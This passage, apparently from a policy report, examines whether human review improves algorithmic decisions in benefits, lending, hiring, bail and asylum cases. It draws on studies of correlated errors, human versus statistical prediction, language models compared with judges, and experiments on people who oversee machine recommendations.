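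She changes 845 of the 3,400 decisions she sees, a reversal rate of about 25%. The error rate is 5%, so the office's critics would be misusing the reversal rate if they cited it as proof that a quarter of its refusals are wrong. The office would also be misusing the figures if it answered that it had to change fewer than 1% of its refusals. Real reversal rates need the same care.

Of the people wrongly refused, 3,500 never ask for a review, and the reviewer turns down another 750 who do. The right of review therefore helps 15% of the people it was meant for. Doubling the share who ask would double that percentage, even if the reviewer's accuracy stayed the same.

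The software's error count of 5,000 could also rise or fall once people can seek human review. Shavell (2006) argued in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of an appeal makes judges' initial decisions better. Software doesn't respond to that threat, but the managers who set its cut-off might, if reversals embarrass them or cost them money. They might also test the software less because they expect the reviewer to catch its mistakes.

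### One fault across many cases

Two offices that each issue 100,000 refusals a year can both average 5,000 errors a year and pose very different risks. In the first, each refusal has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The yearly total then has a standard deviation of about 69 (the square root of 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), so nearly every year brings between 4,800 and 5,200 errors. In the second, the software is perfect except for a 5% chance each year of a fault that makes every refusal wrong. That office makes no errors in about nineteen years out of twenty and 100,000 in the other.

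Even a much weaker correlation between errors can matter. If the correlation is only 0.01 for any two cases, the standard deviation rises from 69 to about 2,180.

Review on request has the same average effect in both offices, leaving 4,345 errors a year, but it helps little in the bad year. When the fault occurs, 30,000 people ask for a review. Even if the office could hear them all, the reviewer would correct 15,000 refusals and leave 85,000 people wrongly refused. An office staffed for 3,400 requests could not handle nearly that many. Shared faults on this scale do happen, as with the income averaging behind Australia's Robodebt scheme.

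A second look is worth much less when it relies on the same information as the first, because the reviewer will probably catch fewer errors. If the fault lies in a database and she checks each claim against that database, she will confirm the error every time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a version of this point for hiring. Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. Under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which both firms sensibly choose it, but would hire better people on average if both used their recruiters.

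This is because the second firm to hire must take the next name on a list whose mistakes have already shaped the first hire. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its first choice, the committee can take the runner-up or meet again the next day to re-rank the remaining candidates. Under their condition it should meet again, and since the new ranking is no more accurate than the old one, the gain comes entirely from the new ranking's independence.

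Their theorem is about competition for candidates, so it supports human review only by analogy. It also concerns algorithms that are somewhat better than people; if the shared algorithm is good enough, everyone should use it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on how much a hiring market can lose in this way. That loss does not look like a serious risk to overall welfare in the markets it models, and the greater worry is the effect on particular people.

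### One person and many deciders

A man who would repay a loan applies to five lenders, each of which wrongly refuses 10% of applicants who would repay. If the lenders err independently, the probability that all five refuse him is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same model, the probability is 1 in 10. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who inspected the lenders one at a time would see no difference.

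*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means that the failures look independent. For the five lenders that share one model, the result is 10,000.

They then tested whether systems that share ingredients fail the same people. They used German credit records and US census data to train models for separate tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance. The models for different tasks were trained either on the same people's records or on different people's. Sharing the records generally made the models fail the same individuals more often, while average error rates stayed nearly identical. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for racial bias could miss it. Sharing a large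 pre-trained model gave mixed results. In the image tests, models trained from scratch failed the same people most often, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The best evidence from real use comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. All were screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The company reused each person's results for any application within 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt someone's applications to several employers. Its models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four, compared with the roughly 3% expected if every position had rejected people independently at the average rate. The researchers' own baseline, which uses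 each position's actual rejection rate, was also lower than the observed figure.

Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected for all ten. In a simulation, Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent. No one in the simulation was rejected by all 495 models.

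Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, which removed most of what recruiters might have agreed on. Real applicants differ in ability, and some of those whom every pymetrics model rejected may have been unsuited to the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they can show that rejections cluster on the same people but not how many were mistakes.

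Buying models from different suppliers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, when chance alone would have produced a match a third of the time. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when different companies had made the models. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' choices of applicants had been independent. Some of the 20% were probably poor candidates, and the firms all used the same job description, which makes agreement more likely.

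Those models are now old, but more accurate models tend to share more errors, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to disagree more. Shared errors also matter to an office that hopes to save money by having a second model do the reviewing. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but there is less reason to expect them to make the same ones as the software.

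### How much the exclusion matters

Raghavan has since co-written the fullest reply to these worries, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The paper responds to critics including Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who warned of "algorithmic leviathans" that shut the same people out of one opportunity after another. Creel and Hellman object to this even when those people do not share a race or sex. Creel's preferred remedy is for firms to add some randomness to their screening.

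Hedden and Raghavan answer that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm affects which ten, and they may not be the same people every year, since a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and experience. Hedden and Raghavan add that recruiters' errors are also correlated, because recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. The figure of 1 in 100,000 for the five lenders is therefore too low for human decision-makers.

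The argument about numbers works for jobs, less well for loans, and hardly at all for benefits. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, separate algorithms would leave fewer people out than a shared one. Their only objection is that this assumes extra jobs. But a benefits office is supposed to pay everyone who qualifies, and a bank can usually lend to one more good customer, so in those cases a shared error can increase the number of people wrongly refused everywhere.

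But independent errors also give more chances to applicants who should be refused. Suppose each of the five lenders wrongly approves 10% of the people who will not repay. If their errors are independent, someone who will not repay and applies to all five has a 41% chance of being approved by at least one, compared with 10% if the lenders share a model.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most compelling. If everyone uses the same system and it always picks what has worked before, better options may never be found. In their simulations, people who shared all their information settled on the worse of two options more often than people split into separate groups. Similarly, a lender doesn't see whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so a reviewer who overturns some of those refusals gives it a little of the missing evidence.

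### Fixing a shared fault

The other reply is that an organisation can repair a shared fault everywhere at once. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan put it bluntly in the title of a New York Times column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). He and his colleagues had found racial bias in an algorithm used in health care. According to the column, which Deccan Herald reprinted under the same title, they built a prototype that would remove the bias, as did the manufacturer, and many health systems accepted the team's offer of free help. He contrasted this with efforts to train people out of their prejudices, which have had modest results at best. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) adds that people who build an algorithm have to be specific in a way that people seldom are, which can make discrimination easier to detect.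 Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) reported plenty of resistance to the column and described a rival camp that wanted AI kept out of some high-stakes decisions.

Suppose that, within a month, the invented office notices and stops the fault that spoils every case. The fault then causes about 8,300 wrong refusals in a bad year and none in other years, an average of roughly 420 a year. The office with 5,000 unconnected errors a year has no single fault to repair, so it goes on making them. An office that finds faults quickly should therefore prefer shared faults to unconnected errors.

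Requests for review are one way to find software faults. About 170 people would ask in a normal month and 2,500 in the month of the fault, an obvious increase. A narrower fault is much harder to notice. If an office with the usual scattered errors also wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year because of an oddity in their records, it will get about 25 extra requests a month beyond its usual 280 or so. A reviewer who handles each file separately may correct all of those cases without noticing that they have the same cause. Someone has to compare the files and have the authority to get the software changed.

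The repair must also cover past decisions. If the office searches its records and reopens the cases the fault affected, it can help even people who never asked for a review, which a reviewer who waits for requests cannot do.

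## Comparisons of human and machine error rates

Psychologists were comparing the accuracy of formulas and people long before anyone could automate an office. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies in which trained staff and simple statistical rules had predicted the same things, such as who would break parole. In nearly all of them, the rules did at least as well as the staff.

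### Formulas and clinicians

Meehl compared two ways of making predictions from a file. In the clinical method, a person reads the file and makes a judgment, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation turns the same facts into a prediction. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) later gathered 136 comparisons and found the mechanical method equal or superior in almost all of them.

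*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%, so many of the comparisons were near-ties. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) combined 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate. The advantage is modest, but it is consistent enough that anyone who thinks their own profession is an exception should provide evidence.

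Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material. This casts doubt on the argument that people should get a hearing because it makes predictions more accurate, since an interview can leave a strong impression that predicts nothing.

Meehl himself thought that a person should sometimes overrule the equation. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. It would be foolish to stick with the equation. Most of the studies gave the person and the formula the same facts, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the person learns something the formula lacks. Catherine Taylor's false background check was such a case. But Meehl and two colleagues later warned that clinicians who are free to look for such exceptions find too many.

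### How far judges disagree

Many official decisions, unlike the clinicians' predictions in these studies, can't be checked against a later outcome, so the best evidence about them comes from comparing officials with each other. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared asylum decisions in the United States, using about 133,000 by asylum officers and 140,000 by immigration judges. Clerks assign the cases within an office at random, so officials there should see a similar mix. In Miami's immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68%.

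Such gaps imply a minimum error rate, if every claim has a right answer and the two Miami judges saw similar claims. The strict judge granted asylum to 5% of the Colombians and the generous judge to 88%. If only 5% deserved it, for example, the generous judge was wrong in at least 83 cases out of 100. Whatever the true share, the two judges' error rates add up to at least 83 percentage points, so on average they were wrong more than 41% of the time. These two judges are an extreme case, but large gaps also appeared in other courts and later years. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a later analysis by a research group at Syracuse University, found that the choice of judge on the same court could shift a typical applicant's chances by more than 56 percentage points.

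The random assignment matters a great deal here. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* explains that Chinese applicants succeed in more than 65% of cases and Mexican applicants in only 15%, so a judge in one city may look harsher than a judge in another merely because they hear different applicants.

The gaps between judges don't show which judge was right. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors considered quotas that would pull every official towards the average, but rejected them partly because the average might be too high or too low. They found that female judges granted asylum at a rate 44% higher than male judges, and that judges who had worked for the immigration authorities granted it less often the longer they had worked there. A judge's sex or work history shouldn't decide whether someone gets deported, but it doesn't follow that the women were right or that the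 former officials were wrong.

The Board of Immigration Appeals was no more consistent. It decided 37% of asylum appeals in the applicant's favour in the 2001 financial year. The rate fell to 13% the next year, after the Attorney General had removed several members and given most cases to one member instead of three, and was 11% by 2005. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues say they cannot know which rate was more just. A reversal rate can therefore depend on who hears the appeals as well as on the original decisions.

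Software would make decisions fairer by removing the disagreement between judges in adjacent courtrooms. But a program can be consistent and still decide cases wrongly, for example by refusing every applicant, including those who qualify.

### Bail in New York

Errors in bail decisions are partly measurable. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and the court later learns whether a released defendant turned up. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used the records of more than 750,000 defendants whom New York City police arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained software to estimate each defendant's chance of failing to appear from age, current charge and criminal record. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of estimated risk, lowest first, until they had released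 as many as the judges had.

The abstract of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reports up to 24.7% less "crime" with no change in the number of people jailed. The word "crime" is misleading here. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's policy digest of the paper, the 24.7% refers to missed court dates, and other types of crime would fall by 11.1%. Or the court could jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. In simulations, the researchers could get these gains while also reducing racial disparities, and they found similar results in national data.

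Nobody released anyone under this rule, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened. They could know whether a defendant came back to court only if a judge had released him, a problem known as *selective labels*. Debevoise & Plimpton pointed out the same gap for refused loans. Missing outcomes would do little harm if judges jailed people at random, but judges may act on things the file leaves out. Suppose a judge jails a man with a clean record because he is drunk and threatening in court. The software has only his record, and it has learned about clean records from the calmer people whom judges released, so it will underestimate his risk.

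Courts can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem by using the differences between judges. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge 80. The court knows how all 90 of the lenient judge's released defendants behaved. The software could then pick the ten riskiest of those 90 to jail, and the researchers could compare the record of the remaining 80 with that of the 80 the strict judge released. The study found that the software chose which additional defendants to jail better than the strict judges did.

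This method can test the software's decisions to jail defendants whom judges released, but not its decisions to release defendants whom judges jailed. For those releases, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded details. They then checked how the gain changed if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested. The 24.7% figure depends on an assumption of this kind, but the comparison between lenient and strict judges does not. The evidence that judges rank defendants badly is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gain.

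They also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and the results suggested that judges treat noise as signal. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later tested New York's judges individually. At least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from a defendant's characteristics, according to Iran's Mehr News, but the effect of replacing judges with an algorithm was ambiguous. Both results can be true because some judges may predict badly while others predict well enough that replacing them all would make some decisions worse.

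### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, and American courts have used it in decisions on bail and sentencing. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared its predictions with those of people recruited online and paid a few dollars at most. The participants read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving their sex, age and criminal history, and predicted who would reoffend within two years. Individuals were right about 62% of the time on average. The majority vote of 20 participants on each defendant was right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

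This result reflects the weakness of COMPAS more than the skill of people. Dressel and Farid also showed that a formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as the commercial tool, which could use 137. Meehl's followers would have expected roughly that.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment under the same conditions and got almost the same result. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether it was correct, whereas a judge may learn only months later that someone she released has been in trouble again, or may never find out. When Lin and colleagues withheld the feedback, participants were much less accurate than the algorithms. The algorithms were also more accurate on three other datasets, and when both they and the participants had more detailed information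 about each defendant.

The repeat study is the better guide to courtroom decisions, though its participants were members of the public rather than judges. Both studies are now dated in any case, because COMPAS and the New York model calculated scores from a few columns of data and could not process a letter from an employer or a doctor.

### Language models and judges

Since 2025, researchers have given several language models tests designed for judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each participant decided an appeal in an invented war crimes case. The versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The model responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, while the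 judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like a judge, but none worked.

The experiment divided 31 judges among four versions of the case, so only about eight judges saw each one. It also did not measure an error rate, because it tested what influences a decision without establishing what should influence it.

*Silicon Formalism* tested GPT-5 and 61 federal judges on which state's law governed a claim over a car accident. The Ukrainian legal site sud.ua reports that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time and the judges 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released four months before GPT-5, scored 50%.

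The 48-point gap overstates how often judges get the law wrong. Judges usually have clerks to research this sort of question, and some of these judges had to apply a looser standard instead of a firm rule. Posner and Saran accept that departing from the standard may be a legitimate use of the discretion it allows. But discretion is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the judges did not do significantly better under the firm rule and some made plain mistakes of fact or law, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. The result is still good evidence in favour of the machine for a benefits office that applies fixed rules to agreed facts.

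*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences that versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper treats this closeness as a sign of greater accuracy but acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

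That argument is stronger than it first looks. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, and the model gives their average, 8. If the right sentence is 8 years, the judges miss by 2.4 years on average and the model is exactly right. If it is 10, they miss by 2.8 years on average and the model by 2. But if it is 12, both the judges' average error and the model's error are 4 years. A model that always gives the average sentence can never miss by more than the judges do on average, but it has no advantage when all the judges who err do so in the same direction.

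Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran the largest of these comparisons with people. In six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions, they gave the same cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lay people and legal professionals, including judges. In each case the legal rule conflicted with what seemed just. People gave some weight to both, while the models followed whichever they had been told to follow and largely disregarded the other. Asking the models for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do.

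Some people will find this reassuring, since a claimant with a strict legal entitlement may well prefer a decider who doesn't care whether she is likeable. Posner, though, thinks a judge's willingness to bend a rule that produces a bad result is a strength, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He also doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its decision, which matters if those reasons are meant to be the explanation owed to a claimant.

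Each of these models is fairly consistent with itself, but they often disagree with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 answers from five AI systems asked whether someone should break a contract when a better offer came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. That gap is wider than the one between the two Miami judges. Lawyers have long disagreed about this question, so neither model is simply wrong. But if a government replaced its judges with one model, everyone's outcome would depend on which model it chose, much as each person's outcome now depends on which judge is assigned.

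None of these experiments tested benefits caseworkers or insurance claims staff, who make far more of the decisions that software is likely to take over. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, and they should do at least as well on questions with a settled answer. There is less reason to expect them to be more flexible, since the models in *Silicon Formalism* that never departed from the law were among the newest it tested.

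### What an error rate leaves out

The errors a researcher can count may not be the ones that matter under the law. Missed court dates were a fair measure for New York, where judges were then required to consider only the risk of flight, but many other states also want judges to consider danger to the public. The COMPAS studies measured reoffending through arrests, so their figures miss unreported crimes and depend partly on where the police patrol. Huq discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a COMPAS score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Even the best available predictor of arrest may not be enough to decide that question.

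Even where the outcome is clear, people may want something other than accuracy. Huq mentions that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective tool for finding defective water pipes. Residents had pressed for a return to having people choose where to dig, which had a far lower hit rate. The change was clearly worse for finding defective pipes quickly. But a family whose pipe turns out to be sound still learns something worth knowing, even though the dig counts as a failure in the hit rate.

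An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed among claimants. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claimants have irregular earnings, and that staff make the wrong decision in 8% of cases in both groups, for a total of 80 errors. Software that is wrong in 2% of the ordinary cases and 22% of the irregular ones would make 40 errors. It would halve the overall error rate but make claimants with irregular earnings nearly three times as likely to get a wrong decision. Those claimants could reasonably object to a policy that denied them a review on the grounds that the software is more accurate on average.

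People showed no clear advantage over the COMPAS algorithm in predicting reoffending for defendants in Broward County. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly marked 40% of black defendants and 25% of white defendants as likely to do so. Dressel and Farid's volunteers, who were not told anyone's race, had similar error rates of 37% and 27%.

Language models compare less favourably with people. Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman of the Hebrew University gave models and about 1,000 people tasks such as deciding how much to lend a small business owner, in a study with more than 43,000 simulated decisions. According to a summary of the study, *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), the models treated otherwise identical people differently according to age, religion and sometimes gender, and these biases could be more systematic than people's and sometimes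 stronger. Different models favoured different groups. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) found only slight effects of gender and almost none of ethnicity when models chose between two candidates. The order of the names mattered much more, and most models tended to prefer the first candidate listed when the choice was for something good, such as a promotion. Rozado did not compare the models with people, who may well have the same preference, but if a firm always listed applicants alphabetically, the models' preference would always favour names earlier in the alphabet.

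Experiments on judges and models supply a tidy set of facts, but in an office the error is often in the facts. Suppose that software decides 99% of cases correctly on clean files and staff decide 95% correctly. Now suppose that one file in ten contains a false fact that would change the result. The software accepts every file as given, so it is wrong in about 10.9% of cases. The staff telephone claimants when something looks odd and so correct half of the bad files, which leaves them wrong in about 9.8% of cases. The staff now make fewer errors than the software, although neither has become better or worse at applying the rules. The ranking might reverse again if the office gave the software a way to query odd entries with claimants. Michigan's MiDAS, whose accusations of fraud were mostly false, shows that an agency can skip such checks altogether.

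## Experiments on people who review machine decisions

The staff in that last example did better than the software because they could telephone claimants. Participants in most experiments on human review can't do this. They see a file and the software's recommendation, and researchers compare their answers with the software's or with those of people who saw only the file. Many laws assume that a person in this position will notice when the software is wrong, but Green (2022) concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that most research contradicts this assumption.

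Nearly all the participants in these experiments make decisions with the help of a decision-support system. They see every case, and nobody has complained about any of the cases. The results are therefore direct evidence about a rule that a person must check every output, but only indirect evidence about a right of human review.

### Lay people with a risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people and gave a percentage chance for each. Some saw only the profile, while others also saw a prediction from software the researchers had trained. The researchers scored each answer as 1 minus the square of its error,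 so predicting a 30% chance of default for a borrower who repaid scored 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

In predictions about defendants, people working alone scored an average of 0.750, people who saw the software's prediction scored 0.774, and the software alone scored 0.803. The order was the same for loans. Seeing the software's prediction helped people, but they still did worse than the software alone, and the groups that copied it most often tended to score best.

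In most versions of the experiment, participants relied on the software about as much when its prediction was poor as when it was good, and in three of the five versions involving defendants they relied on it less as its predictions improved. They also could not judge how accurate the software was, or how accurate they were themselves.

If a reviewer departs from right and wrong outputs equally often, her catch rate can't exceed her false override rate, so the ratio of the first to the second is at most 1. In the hypothetical benefits office, checking every refusal reduced errors only if that ratio was above 19. The comparison is rough, because Green and Chen's participants gave probabilities and didn't approve or refuse anyone, but the gap between 1 and 19 is large.

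The software also influenced people differently depending on the defendant's race. When its prediction was higher than people's unaided estimate, participants who saw the plain prediction moved about half way towards it for black defendants and about an eighth of the way for white ones. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk by Chen on the same line of work, adds that seeing a risk score made participants more risk-averse. So a score may change how much risk a person will accept as well as her estimate of it, even though the people who buy scores for courts haven't decided that it should.

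The participants were members of the public earning a few dollars, and no defendant's freedom depended on their answers. A more serious limit, for the question of review, is that they saw only the same few facts as the software, plus each defendant's race and sex. An experiment like this can show how well people second-guess a prediction, but it gives them no chance to notice that the software used another person's record.

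### Advice that fits what people already think

The evidence that automation bias explains poor review is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about that teacher. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. People may well defer too much to both, but this result gives no sign that they defer more to machines.

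In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether or not a machine had made the prediction. This is *selective adherence*, in which people accept advice that matches their prejudices and question the rest. The pattern did not reappear in a third study, conducted with Dutch civil servants soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. The officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination at the time.

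*‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock crime-prediction system, found something similar without the ethnic element. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. An officer like this will catch a recommendation that he knows from experience is absurd, but he will also reject a correct one that surprises him and let through any mistake he would have made himself.

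The largest of these experiments on working professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done sums for five minutes and played a game that measured whether they would repay money entrusted to them. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

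A third of the professionals chose without software. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed it as readily as the second group followed the fair model.

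None of the professionals followed either model slavishly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the grades still affected whom they favoured. Without software they favoured women, with the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men over women and Germans over Italians. So an overseer can often ignore a machine's advice and still pass on its bias, because she isn't ignoring it in the cases where it is biased. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that an employer's oversight is good.

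EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, took it to show that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. That is a fair reading for recruiters working under ordinary commercial incentives. But most participants could earn the most by following the generic model, and nobody paid them to stop discrimination. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer instructions on when to override. The experiment did not include reviewers whose only job was to look for unfair refusals, who might do better.

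### When a person and a machine beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses performance differences in standard deviations so that it can compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and spotting fake reviews.

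On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The first result is encouraging for an office that would otherwise rely on its existing staff. For an office that would otherwise let the software run by itself, the relevant comparison is with the software alone, and that result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better.

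Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one series of experiments. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate software.

| Task | Software alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The table doesn't give catch rates, but these figures put limits on them. With the birds, the software was wrong on 27 pictures in 100 and the number of right answers rose by 17, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, a catch rate of at least 63%. With the hotel reviews, people must have changed at least 4 of the software's 73 right answers to wrong ones, or more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

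An office that buys software because it is more accurate than its staff is in the same situation as the hotel review experiment, where the software was more accurate than people. An office that buys cheap software less accurate than its staff is closer to the bird experiment, where people were more accurate, and it should keep its staff checking the results. Michigan's MiDAS was probably a case of the second kind, since its fraud accusations were false much less often when people worked with it. However, AI has improved greatly since these experiments, so people are now more accurate than software on fewer tasks.

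Some of the averages may slightly understate how well the people did, because the benchmark was the better of two measured scores, which luck can inflate. The results also varied widely between experiments, and most experiments took place on researchers' own platforms instead of in working offices. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input, which is only one way to divide the work. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their small average gain is too uncertain to rely on.

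### Judges with and without a score

Trials in real courts avoid some of these problems. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings at which the judge would receive the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and criminal history that comes with a recommendation. The judge either released the defendant on a promise to return or required cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 of these cases.

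They counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone on a promise who then missed court or committed a crime. The first kind of error can't be observed, for the same reason as in the New York bail study, but random assignment let them measure the change in errors without knowing the total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 defendants and the judge releases 750 of them. Without the score, 600 of those released behave and 150 don't. With it, 620 behave and 130 don't. Because the groups were formed at random, roughly the same number in each would have behaved if released. With the score, the judge released 20 more of these defendants, so he must have demanded cash from 20 fewer of them. He also released 20 fewer who misbehaved, so the score prevented 40 errors, regardless of how many remain.

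In Dane County, the judge agreed with the score's recommendation in about 70% of cases when he hadn't seen it and about 75% when he had, but the researchers detected no improvement in the accuracy of his decisions. Following the recommendation automatically would have done worse than the judge's own decisions, when measured by missed court dates and by new violent crime. A language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested on the same cases also did worse than the judge, though models have improved a lot since 2024.

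This may not contradict the New York result, in which software chose better than judges, because the New York researchers made their software release exactly as many people as the judges did. In Dane County, among the cases the judge decided unaided, the score recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants and the judge required it for about 25%. Many of the score's errors were recommending bail for people who would have behaved. Its predictions may have been decent and its cut-off too strict, and the county could have changed the cut-off.

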